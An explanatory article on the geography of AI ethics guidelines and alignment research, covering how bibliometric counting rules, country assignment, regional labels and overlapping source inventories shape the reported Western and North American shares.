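# Where AI ethics guidelines and alignment research are published, and what the counts show

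## What do these studies count, and how do they give a work a country?

AI ethics and AI alignment are related fields concerned with artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics deals with moral questions about the technology, such as whether a program that screens job applicants treats them fairly, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how much applicants may learn about how it reached a decision. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that aims for systems that work as intended without harmful side effects. These fields have produced a great deal of writing since the mid-2010s, and several groups of researchers have tried to map where it comes from. Most of what they counted came from institutions in North America and Europe, with China second or third in some of the research counts.

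Part of this writing is made up of guideline documents, which are statements of principles or recommendations for AI published by governments, companies, professional associations, research bodies or civil society groups. Nearly all of them are soft law, meaning rules or commitments that are not legally binding. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) classed 98% of the 200 documents they collected for *Worldwide AI ethics* as soft law. Guideline documents are also grey literature, meaning that organisations publish them on their own websites or as reports rather than in journals, and scholarly databases do not list them.

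The rest are research papers, which those databases do list, along with their authors, addresses and citations. This makes papers suitable for bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications.

People ask where this work comes from because it concerns values, and values and institutions vary from place to place. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that research on fair software was concentrated in the Global North (loosely, the world's richer countries) and called for more voices from elsewhere because societies interpret fairness differently. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) describe a case in which differences between countries harmed pupils. When the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the British A-level exams, an algorithm predicted pupils' grades, partly from their mock exams. Schools in Bangladesh that teach A-levels don't usually hold mock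 exams, so their pupils sat hurriedly arranged tests. Where a school had no digital record of its past results, the algorithm used international averages, which were lower than what the school's pupils had actually achieved.

### Output, attention and framing

The complaint that the West dominates AI ethics can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a few places publish most of the documents and papers. Counting addresses is a direct test of this claim, within the limits of the count.

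Another claim is that researchers, lawmakers and companies mostly notice work from those places. This is usually measured by citations. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) ranked 47,331 AI papers posted online between January and September 2023 by how far each paper's citations exceeded the average for papers posted in the same week. American institutions led the top 40, Chinese ones came next, and European ones hardly appeared.

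The number of papers a country publishes is a poor guide to how often its typical paper is cited. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, studied 692 papers on bias in AI and found no significant link between a country's number of papers and the median citations per paper. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched. The United States had by far the most papers, but its median was 13 citations, compared with 21 for Canada. The test covered only eleven countries. It also used medians rather than totals, so a country with hundreds of papers could still receive most of the citations.

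The strongest claim, about framing, is that the concerns of a few places determine which problems people in the field consider central, how they state them and what they would count as a solution. Counting addresses or citations cannot establish this. For instance, a hundred papers from one country might all address a problem that someone in another country posed. To support the claim, someone has to read the works and show that concerns differ by place and that authors elsewhere adopted one set of concerns instead of developing their own.

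Writers on the subject easily slide between these claims. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the first large surveys of guidelines, move within two sentences from noting the scarcity of African and South American issuers, to saying that richer countries are "shaping this debate", to worrying that local knowledge is neglected. Shrestha and colleagues also argue from output to framing. American authors lead more than half of the papers on general fairness, and medical and other applied researchers take their definitions and benchmarks from that area, so local assumptions could spread widely. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their data do not directly establish that the resulting methods work less well elsewhere.

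### Drawing up the list

Counting works by country first requires deciding which works to include. Research on fairness, accountability and transparency is usually called AI ethics literature. The AI safety literature is harder to define, and databases often define it broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project that shares a database of over 280 million scholarly articles with a Georgetown University research centre, sorts papers with an automatic classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its definition of AI safety includes robustness, unwanted bias and explainability as well as value alignment, so alignment research is only part of what such a count covers. When two people independently applied ETO's definition to the same 256 articles, they agreed on 75%.

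The topics a study includes can change each country's share of the papers. In the corpus of Shrestha and colleagues, China has 17% of the first-authored papers on bias in language models and language processing, but about 1% of those on general fairness. A count of fairness research that excludes work on language models therefore omits much of China's contribution.

The studies also searched for papers in different ways. Lenders and Oloo looked for papers on algorithmic fairness in Web of Science, a general index of journals and conferences, in the legal database HeinOnline, and in the proceedings of two conferences on AI ethics. They tried searching for "bias" but dropped it because it is also a technical term in mathematics and brought in too many irrelevant papers. Shrestha and colleagues built their search strings around "bias", then added papers by following citations, which helps to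 fill gaps but tends to lead back to works that people already cite.

No index exists for guideline documents. Corrêa and colleagues started from two public inventories, one with 167 documents and one with 90, removed the duplicates, and then searched the web in five languages. They rightly object to earlier surveys that filtered documents by popularity. A list of well-known documents partly measures attention, and readers will mistake a map drawn from it for a map of output. This is one form of coverage bias, which arises when a search or a database finds works from some places or languages more readily than others.

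Lenders and Oloo's search returned 6,027 papers, which they screened down to 1,570. They judged relevance mainly by title and checked the abstract when in doubt. They also excluded papers not in English, so any relevant papers in Chinese or Portuguese, for example, were not counted.

### Finding an address

Most counts of research take a paper's country from its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on the paper. ETO's software matches each affiliation, as the author wrote it, to a standard name for the organisation. If the organisation has an entry in ROR, an open registry of research organisations, the software takes the country from that entry. If not, a model supplies the country from other information. If that also fails, the country field stays empty, as it does for 28% of the distinct organisations in the database.

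The country assigned to a paper reflects where its author worked at the time. A professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts as American on her earlier papers and British on her later ones, regardless of her nationality, first language or schooling.

Two thirds of the guideline documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected name no authors, so surveys assign each document to the country of the institution that issued it. That country is less clear for companies and international bodies. Jobin and colleagues list the principles of DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, under the UK, and those of a worldwide engineers' association under "international".

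A work can also be assigned to the country it is about. Lenders and Oloo recorded this country separately, taking it from any place the title or abstract mentioned. A British team's study of policing in Delhi counts as British by authorship and Indian by subject.

### Sharing out the credit

A paper with authors in one country poses no further problem. Papers with authors in several do, and the rule for crediting them can change the answer a great deal. Take an invented list of four papers:

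- Paper A has a first author in Kenya and three co-authors in the United States.
- Paper B has a single author, in the United States.
- Paper C has a first author in Britain and two co-authors in India.
- Paper D gives no address.

Whole counting gives full credit for a paper to every country among its authors' affiliations. The United States gets one credit each for papers A and B, so it is credited with two of the four papers, or 50%.

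Fractional counting gives each paper one credit and divides it. If every author receives an equal share, the United States gets three quarters of the credit for A and all of the credit for B, which is 1.75 of the 4 credits, or 44%.

First-author counting credits a paper only to the country of its first author. Paper A goes to Kenya and paper C to Britain. That leaves the United States with only paper B, or 25% of the total.

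| Credits from papers A, B and C | Whole | Fractional, by author | Fractional, by country | First author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Britain | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US share of all four papers | 50% | 44% | 37.5% | 25% |
| US share without paper D | 67% | 58% | 50% | 33% |

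The treatment of paper D affects the American share as much as the counting rule does. Keeping D in the total treats it as coming from outside the United States. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that papers without addresses come from the same places as papers with them, and raises the American share to 67%, 58% or 33%, depending on the rule. If D was American, the true figure under whole counting is 75%. One study could therefore report 25% and another 67% from the same four papers, without a mistake in either.

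Fractional counting has variants, as the table shows. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish four, which divide a paper equally among its authors, addresses, organisations or countries. In their example, a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Dividing by organisation gives each organisation half the paper, while dividing by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The split by author is likely to be closer to the work each organisation put in, so Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide by author or address. If an author has two affiliations, each gets part of her share.

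The right rule depends on what the count is for. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) treats whole counting as a measure of participation in research and of access to its knowledge. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the common criticism that whole counting makes the countries' totals add up to more than the number of papers, as in the example, where three papers produce five credits. Fractional credits add up to the number of papers and come closer to measuring contribution.

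First-author counting suits questions about who led the work, if the first author did lead it. Waltman and van Eck point out that this assumption does not apply in fields where papers list authors alphabetically.

The counting method also changes real rankings. Fractional counting reduces a country's credit only for papers with authors in more than one country, so countries whose researchers often write with foreigners lose the most. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) found that switching from whole to fractional counting lowered the UK, France, Canada and Australia in a ranking of all scientific output and raised India, Russia, South Korea and Brazil. In the data from *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications*, the same switch lowered the American figure for highly cited papers more than the Chinese one.

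The counting rule also changes the results for the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected. The United States leads under any of these rules, but it has 389 of the 692 papers (56%) by whole counting and 337 (49%) by first author. The UK is second by whole counting, with 79 papers to China's 60. China is second by first author, with 51 to the UK's 47, because British researchers more often joined papers that someone elsewhere led.

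Many bibliometric studies give no reason for the counting method they use. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 distinct methods. In an earlier sample of 99 bibliometric studies examined by Gauffriau, the choice of method could have affected the results of two thirds.

### A share of what?

A percentage also needs a denominator, and the choice implies what an even spread would look like. The simplest measure is a country's share of all papers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) instead divides that share by the country's share of the world's population, so 1 means proportional representation and anything higher means over-representation. It covers papers from FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, and assigns each paper to a country by the people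 it studied. The same calculation works for authors' countries. With 56% of the papers on AI bias and about 4% of the world's population, the United States would score about 13.

Guideline counts can also be compared with research output. Corrêa and colleagues cite figures of 102,161 AI papers published by China in 2019 and 74,386 by the United States, yet they found more than five times as many American guideline documents as Chinese ones. The Chinese count is surprisingly low if guidelines are expected to follow research, and they suspect that their own languages and search methods partly explain it.

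To describe the concentration of a whole list in one number, some studies use the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. For *n* countries with *x*₁ to *x*ₙ papers it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in paper counts between all pairs of countries, counting each pair twice. If every country has the same number of papers, *G* is 0. If one country has all the papers, *G* is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as the number of countries grows.

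If four countries have 1, 1, 2 and 6 papers, the gaps between the six pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16, or 32 counting each pair twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, so *G* is 32/80 = 0.40. Adding four countries that published nothing raises *G* to 0.70, even though the ten papers are the same.

Shrestha and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.78 for first-authored papers across the 52 countries that contributed to their corpus. If they had included all of the world's roughly 195 countries, counting the absent ones as zeros, the coefficient would be about 0.94. Two Gini coefficients are therefore comparable only if both studies treated absent countries the same way. The coefficient also does not depend on which countries publish the most, so it would be the same if the United States and Nepal swapped paper counts.

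### The West, the Global North and WEIRD

Most summaries of these counts end by sorting countries into two camps, and the names for the camps are not interchangeable.

"The West" is a cultural and historical label. Septiandri and colleagues take their definition from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who divided the world into civilisations. He traced Western civilisation to ancient Greece and Rome and counted Christianity, the Latin alphabet and democratic government among its features. Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina fall outside this definition.

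"Global North" and "Global South" are economic labels, and studies draw the line between them differently. Lenders and Oloo, who refer to a classification by the UN's trade and development body, put Europe, Northern America, Israel, Japan, Australia and New Zealand in the North. Their South includes the rest of Asia, so a paper from Seoul counts as Southern. UNCTADstat, the same UN body's statistics service, now groups South Korea with the developed economies and all of Latin America and the Caribbean with the developing ones.

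WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Henrich and colleagues coined the term in 2010 for the people that researchers study, because so much supposed knowledge about human behaviour came from undergraduates at Western universities (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023, *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*). Septiandri and colleagues use Huntington's list to classify countries as Western or not. They measure education by average years of schooling, industrialisation by output per head, wealth by income per head and democracy by a score for political rights.

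| | West (Huntington) | Global North (Lenders and Oloo) | Developed (UNCTADstat) | WEIRD (Septiandri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | All but "Western" |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | All but "Western" |
| Chile, Argentina | No | No | No | All but "Western" |

A Japanese company's AI principles thus count as evidence against Western dominance but for Northern dominance. WEIRD describes authors poorly. It is applied to whole nations and, as Seaborn and colleagues object, misses differences of identity and social group within them. It also refers to the people who supplied the data, so a team in Nairobi that tests a fairness method on American court records is based in the Global South but has a WEIRD sample.

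## Where do the published guidelines come from?

Surveys of guideline documents broadly agree that most come from North America and Europe. In the four surveys that give enough detail to calculate a regional share, those two regions account for between 61% and 71% of the documents. Shares for single countries vary more, from 18% to 29% for the United States and from zero to 5.5% for China. Later teams started partly from the lists of earlier ones, so the surveys overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate searches would have given.

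### Eighty-four documents

Jobin and colleagues ended their search on 23 April 2019 with 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. They assign 21 to the United States, 13 to the UK, four to Japan, and three each to Germany, France and Finland. The European Union has 19, with 13 from member states and six from European bodies. No African or South American country appears on its own.

The June 2019 preprint has slightly different figures: 20 American documents and 14 British ones. Before the article came out in print that September, Jobin and colleagues moved one document, the Information Accountability Foundation's framework for big-data analysis, from Britain to the United States. The EU total leaves out Britain, which was still a member in April 2019. With Britain, the EU has 32 documents, about 50% more than the United States.

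Their table lists the issuer of every document, so readers can check the counts. The United States and Canada have 22 documents, and Europe has 34, including one each from Norway and Iceland. Together they account for 56 of the 84 documents, or 67%. Nine come from elsewhere: four from Japan and one each from Australia, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The other 19 are not assigned to a country; 16 are labelled "international" and three have no label. Excluding those 19, North America and Europe account for 56 of 65 documents, or 86%.

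The United States leads Britain by 21 to 13 in documents, but only by 15 to 13 in issuing organisations. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has three reports on the list, and IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the US government's National Science and Technology Council have two documents each, while each British document comes from a different issuer. The count also isn't adjusted for length or purpose. A company's short list of principles for its own staff counts as much as a House of Lords report, and 24 of the 84 documents address only the issuer's own members, employees or similar groups.

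The table has no issuer from China, probably partly because of when the search ended. Two of the best-known Chinese documents, the *Beijing AI Principles* and the government's *Governance Principles* for a new generation of AI, came out just afterward, in May and June 2019. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* identifies the *Governance Principles* as the domestic guideline that Chinese scholars refer to most. But a Chinese government-backed white paper on AI standards dates from 2018, and Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard included it in a survey published in early 2020. Jobin and colleagues searched in five European languages, but not in Chinese.

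### The "international" documents

Some of the 16 documents with this label come from bodies that governments set up or take part in, such as the leaders of the G7 and UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science. Others have clear ties to particular countries or regions. Two are sets of principles from trade associations headquartered in Washington, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. Two more are successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York with members around the world. A report on malicious uses of AI lists two British universities' research centres and three American organisations as its issuers. A statement on radiology has "European and North American" in its title.

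Counting the IEEE and the two trade associations as American raises the United States from 21 documents to 25, or 30% of the total. One could go further and assign every document by its issuer's head office, except the four from intergovernmental bodies, groups attached to them or the world's data protection commissioners. This would move twelve documents, all with issuers in North America or Europe.

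| Treatment of the 16 "international" documents | From North America or Europe | Share of all 84 | Share of documents with a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels as printed | 56 | 67% | 86% of 65 |
| IEEE and US trade associations count as American | 60 | 71% | 87% of 69 |
| All twelve with a head office in either region count there | 68 | 81% | 88% of 77 |

The label raises the share of all documents from 67% to 81% but barely changes the share among documents with a place. The second share is therefore safer to quote when comparing regions, as long as the reader knows that it leaves out documents without a place.

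There is a reasonable case against relabelling. An engineer in Bangalore can belong to the IEEE and sit on its committees, and labelling documents by head office would make UNESCO's French. But the printed labels don't follow a clear rule either. The table lists the Association for Computing Machinery as American, although it, like the IEEE, is a professional society based in New York with members in many countries.

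### Later counts

Several early surveys were designed to compare principles, and their samples are poor evidence about geography because the selection rules determined much of the geographic distribution. Corrêa and colleagues describe two of these surveys. Fjeld and colleagues chose 36 prominent documents, partly so they would fit side by side in one chart. Their sample included documents from Latin America, East and South Asia, the Middle East, North America and Europe. Thilo Hagendorff reviewed about twenty guidelines that he judged relevant to international debate. He excluded documents that dealt with only one country, except those from the United States and China and their counterparts from the EU. He also excluded company principles, except those of a few organisations with wide media coverage, including Google, Microsoft and IBM.

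The review *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) compares 54 declarations published between 2017 and 2025, 45 of them national. It includes prominent national declarations from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, but omits Australia because a single country would have represented a whole continent. Because the sample is balanced by region, it can't show which regions publish the most.

Among the earlier counts, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) is the closest in design to that of Jobin and colleagues, and is by two of the same researchers. This report for the Council of Europe found 116 documents issued up to February 2020. It attributes 29.5 to the United States and 17.5 to the UK. The halves suggest that the report split joint documents between countries. Germany has eight, Japan six and China three. Mexico and Russia appear for the first time, with one each, but Africa and South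 America are still absent.

Ienca and Vayena left out intergovernmental organisations, yet 13 of their documents have no country. These affect one of their report's main figures, which puts 46% of the documents in member countries of the Council of Europe, 32% in observer countries such as the United States and Japan, and 21%, or 25 documents, in countries that are neither. The countries named in that last group, such as China, India and Singapore, have only 11 documents between them, so most of the 13 without a country must also be counted there. The 21% therefore does not measure the contribution of the rest of the world.

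Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents, more than twice as many as Jobin and colleagues did in 2019. The documents were published between 2014 and 2022 and come from 37 countries. The United States has 58, the UK 24, Germany 20, Canada and China 11 each, and Japan eight. Latin America has seven, three of them from Brazil, and Africa and India have one each. North America and Western Europe together have 132, or 66%, almost exactly the same share as in Jobin and colleagues' list.

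Corrêa, who worked in Brazil and Germany, says in Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* that the team sought documents from Asia, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere because earlier work had centred on North America and Europe. The larger sample added documents from China and Latin America, but also many more from places that were already represented. Germany's count, for example, rose from three to 20.

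Britain and Germany issued 44 of the 63 documents counted under Western Europe. The continent as a whole is less active than such totals suggest. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* found that only 14 of 50 member states had issued guidelines on the ethics of AI, whether for health or across sectors.

Researchers at Arizona State University made a much larger collection, though its published results give less detail about countries. They found 634 soft law programmes published by the end of 2019. Soft law includes technical standards, certification schemes and voluntary bans as well as principles. According to *Soft law 2.0*, about 54% of the programmes originated in the United States, in international organisations or in Europe. Its percentages for types of issuer are consistent with totals of 163 American, 105 international and 70 European programmes,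 which would make the American share about 26%.

"Europe" here probably means mostly Europe-wide bodies. Only one of the 70 European programmes seems to come from the private sector alone, whereas Corrêa and colleagues found six corporate documents in Germany. Gutierrez and Marchant also mention the UK separately from Europe when they describe the same collection in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The 54% is therefore not comparable with the regional shares in the other surveys, and would be higher if it included Britain, Germany and France.

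The newest large count is *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It covers 734 instruments that 78 countries and regional organisations issued up to the end of 2024. It is broader than a survey of guidelines, since more than half of the entries are government programmes, national strategies, laws or binding agreements. Recommendations and voluntary commitments, the types closest to guideline documents, make up 305 entries.

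The United States again has the most instruments, with 131, followed by the UK with 50, Germany with 33, France with 28, China with 27, Australia with 26 and India with 25. North America has 147 and Europe and Central Asia 299, together 61% of the total. The report gives their shares as 21% and 43%, or 64% together. Those figures match the counts if one leaves out the 38 instruments that belong to several countries, so the difference is a smaller case of the "international" problem.

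| | Sample ends | Documents | US | UK | Germany | China | India | North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | April 2019 | 84 | 21 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Ienca and Vayena | February 2020 | 116 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 71% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 2022 | 200 | 58 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 66% |
| Igarapé Institute | End of 2024 | 734 | 131 | 50 | 33 | 27 | 25 | 61% |

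The regions in the last column don't match exactly. Corrêa and colleagues give a figure for Western Europe only, and the Igarapé Institute adds Central Asia. All four percentages are shares of the whole sample, including documents without a country.

India's total depends heavily on which kinds of document a survey counts. It has one or two in each of the first three surveys and 25 in the fourth, which includes government programmes. The American share falls from 29% in the survey by Corrêa and colleagues to 18% in the fourth.

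The Igarapé Institute reports that the Global South's share of new instruments grew from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. The institute counts China, India and Singapore as part of the South, and these three countries account for 76 of the 183 Southern instruments. Much of the recent rise in share comes from a fall in Europe. Europe and Central Asia issued 52 instruments in 2022 and 22 in 2024, while the total for all regions outside Europe and North America fell only from 32 to 29. The institute warns that its entries for 2024 may be incomplete.

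Totals over longer periods are steadier, and they show growth. Latin America, South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa together issued 35 instruments from 2015 to 2019 and 86 from 2020 to 2024. Their share of the world total rose from about 11% to 21%. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for a small part of this growth, going from three instruments to twelve.

### Do the countries that build AI write the guidelines?

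Corrêa and colleagues observe that most of their documents come from "AI-developing" countries and few from countries that mainly use the technology. They suggest that developing AI could lead a country to produce more guidelines, because companies create most AI systems and quickly proposed rules for themselves when the public and politicians began to demand regulation. Investors put more than $52 billion into AI in the United States in 2021, so one would expect many American documents.

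Jobin and colleagues mention the criticism that companies use guidelines to avoid regulation. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) classify the motivations behind such documents, including both obvious and less obvious goals.

A country's share of the guidelines does not closely follow its share of AI development, which suggests that building AI is not the main reason guidelines are published there. The Igarapé Institute cites a Stanford University count of 109 notable AI models, of which 61 came from the United States, 25 from Western Europe and 15 from China. The United States has 56% of the models but 18% of the policy instruments the institute counted, and China has 14% of the models but 4% of the instruments. Western Europe has 23% of the models, while Europe and Central Asia together have 41% of the instruments.

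Counting notable models is a narrow way to measure AI development, but a broader measure doesn't support the explanation either. Corrêa and colleagues cite a Stanford ranking of national AI activity that puts the United States first, China second and India third, yet their sample has only one document from India. They suspect their search missed documents from India and China. If it did, the explanation may fit the actual distribution of guidelines better than it fits their sample, but the sample can't be used as evidence for it.

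Looking at who issued the documents is a more direct test. If the United States leads because AI companies publish guidelines to answer their critics, companies should have issued many of the American documents and few of those from countries without a large AI industry. The first two rows of the table below come from a recount of Jobin and colleagues' list, with OpenAI classified as a company.

| | Documents | Governments | Companies | Others |
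|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Jobin and colleagues) | 21 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Asia and Australia (Jobin and colleagues) | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| North America (Corrêa and colleagues) | 69 | 12 | 24 | 33 |
| Global North (Igarapé Institute) | 516 | 327 | 68 | 121 |
| Global South (Igarapé Institute) | 183 | 168 | 5 | 10 |

The American rows partly fit the explanation. Companies are the largest single group in North America in Corrêa and colleagues' sample, and all the American companies on Jobin and colleagues' list are technology firms, such as Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. But the column of others is longer, and consists of non-profit groups, research institutes and professional associations, such as the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Medical Association. Many of these don't build AI, and some exist largely to criticise the companies that do.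 One can still connect them to the industry, since a large industry attracts critics, but this isn't self-regulation.

Nine European companies appear on the list of Jobin and colleagues, but only one, DeepMind, was a leading developer of AI models. The others include the telephone companies Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, the Finnish financial group OP, and the British arms of the consultancies PwC and Accenture. These are mainly firms that use AI or advise others on using it. The data protection authorities of France, Norway and the UK also have one document each on the list.

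China has large AI companies, yet universities and other academic institutions issued five of the 11 Chinese documents that Corrêa and colleagues found. A strong AI industry evidently doesn't always lead companies to publish many principles, or at least principles that a search from abroad would find.

The Global South issued 168 of the 495 government instruments in the Igarapé database (34%), but only 15 of the 204 instruments from companies, non-profits, universities and intergovernmental bodies (7%). Much of the gap between North and South therefore comes from organisations outside national government.

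Some of that contrast may come from the Igarapé Institute's sources. Nearly half of its entries come from a policy tracker run by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and that tracker leaves out companies and civil society groups. A Southern company's principles could enter the database only through another source, and the older inventories that supplied many non-government documents contain mostly Northern ones. The institute acknowledges the possible bias but thinks the regional contrast is still clear. The recount of Jobin and colleagues' list supports that view. Governments issued seven of the nine documents from Asia and Australia and two of the 21 from the United States, though these numbers are small and that search also had gaps.

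Other surveys have similar problems with company documents. Ienca and Vayena searched for statements of principles on the websites of 45 firms from a magazine's list of top AI companies. That is a sensible way to find documents, but it makes AI developers more likely to appear than, say, banks or hospitals that use AI, so the result can't be evidence that developers write more of them.

Wealth explains some cases that AI development doesn't. About 74% of the Igarapé Institute's instruments come from high-income countries. (Its figures for the other income groups seem to be mislabelled, since they give upper-middle-income countries a total of three instruments, when China alone has 27.) Singapore, with about six million people, has 24 instruments, while Mexico has six, Brazil five and Nigeria three. Guidelines on AI in healthcare show a similar pattern. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* selected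 eight, of which two came from intergovernmental organisations and six from the UK, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The institute finds the closest match with the International Monetary Fund's index of countries' readiness for AI. But one of the index's four components is a country's legal framework, so a country that has made a lot of AI policy may score well for that reason, which makes the match weaker evidence. Wealth also doesn't explain why India, a lower-middle-income country, has more instruments than Singapore, or why rich Gulf states such as Qatar have so few.

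The issuer data seem to reflect two patterns. Governments in many countries, including poorer ones, now publish strategies and recommendations whether or not the country builds much AI. Companies, campaign groups, research institutes and professional bodies also publish guidelines, which the surveys find mostly in North America and Europe. In the United States, a large AI industry helps to produce these guidelines. In Europe, regulators, consultancies and companies that use AI publish many of the documents the surveys count.

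## Which guidelines do the surveys miss?

These surveys all acknowledge that they are incomplete. Missing documents distort the regional shares only if a survey misses a larger proportion from some regions than from others. Missing a third of the documents from every region would leave the shares unchanged, but missing a tenth of those from Europe and most of those from Asia would make the shares badly wrong.

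### How a document gets onto a list

In 2018 the Chinese internet company Tencent published ARCC, a framework calling for AI that is available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) mentions it among the main Chinese initiatives. Jobin and colleagues collected guidelines until April 2019, but ARCC isn't on their list. Corrêa and colleagues later included it in theirs.

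Jobin and colleagues found documents in four ways. They went through four English-language web pages that collected links on the subject. They searched Google for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical artificial intelligence", and checked the first 200 results for each. They followed the references in documents they had already accepted, and they added documents they came across while analysing the rest. Their tables record the way they found nearly every document, so we can see which ways reached beyond Europe and North America.

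| Route | Documents | From Asia or Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Link collections | 27 | 5 |
| Google | 28 | 2 |
| References in other guidelines | 17 | 0 |
| Added during the analysis | 12 | 2 |

None of the four routes produced a document from an African or Latin American country. Following references made the list longer but no less geographically skewed. It produced no documents from Asia or Australia either, as one would expect if Western guidelines mostly cite one another.

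Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in the five languages they speak: English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They searched in English, so accepting the other four seems to have made little difference. Only two of the 84 documents are listed under a non-English title, one French and one Italian, and neither came from the Google search.

Language is probably not the only reason they missed ARCC. Corrêa and colleagues don't list Chinese among their languages but quote ARCC in English, so a translation evidently existed by then. The people who compile lists also have to know that a document exists. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) reports that many Chinese researchers know the English-language statements, while few people outside China have heard of those by Tencent and Baidu.

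Some Chinese documents reach foreign surveys because someone translates them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2018 white paper on AI standards, and Corrêa and colleagues cite that translation. CSET also translated a national expert committee's norms, as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard accepted documents in Chinese, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but they wanted only a few dozen prominent documents.

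Survey teams also exclude some of the documents they find. Jobin and colleagues excluded legislation, official standards, academic articles, books, blog posts, videos and anything by an individual author. Other teams used different criteria. In 2019 Research ICT Africa, a South African institute, published recommendations on including sub-Saharan Africa in global AI ethics. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) treats this text as a guideline with six principles, one of which is to define African values for AI and align frameworks with them. Corrêa and colleagues cite the same text among African works that were not in the format they were looking for.

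### Surveys that share their sources

Corrêa and colleagues started their survey from two inventories. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, compiled the larger one. Yi Zeng, who played a key part in writing the *Beijing AI Principles*, started the other, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. Together the inventories had 257 entries, including duplicates, and the finished survey has 200 documents, so they probably supplied much of it.

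In *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), AlgorithmWatch reported that most entries in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) came from wealthy OECD countries and that the global South was poorly represented. Corrêa and colleagues counted only two documents from southern Africa and southern Asia in the inventory, and none from Latin America. The inventory had no dedicated funding and was last updated in April 2020, so it has nothing from the last two years that Corrêa and colleagues cover. AlgorithmWatch stopped taking submissions in 2024, after attempts to crowdsource the list had failed.

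The inventory also overlaps with the list of Jobin and colleagues. Three of AlgorithmWatch's first six entries in alphabetical order are on that list: documents by Accenture UK, a Japanese government advisory board and Italy's digital agency.

Similar results from several surveys are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of missing any given Indonesian guideline. Two independent searches would have a 36% chance of both missing it, and three would have a 22% chance of all missing it. If all three start from the same inventory and add little of their own, that chance stays close to 60%.

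Shared sources also make a common method of estimating what is missing unreliable. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking 100, releasing them and later catching another 100. If 25 of the second catch have marks, they conclude that the lake holds about 400 fish. Two surveys of guidelines could be treated like the two catches, with the guidelines that appear in both counted as the marked fish. But if the second survey copies much of the first, the overlap might be 80 instead of 25, which would lower the estimate to 125 and make the surveys look more complete than they are.

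Newer studies also share an inventory, though a different one from the earlier studies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) takes its documents mainly from the OECD's policy repository, which also supplied nearly half of the Igarapé Institute's entries. AGORA, another large archive, is heavily weighted towards US documents. ETO, which runs it, tries to include every US federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, enacted or proposed, but collects documents from other countries ad hoc.

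### The argument from China and India

Corrêa and colleagues distrust their map because it shows so few documents from China and India, both prominent in AI. In the Stanford figures they cite, India has the highest concentration of AI talent. They think people in both countries are having a lively discussion about AI ethics, but in languages the team can't read and in forms it did not look for.

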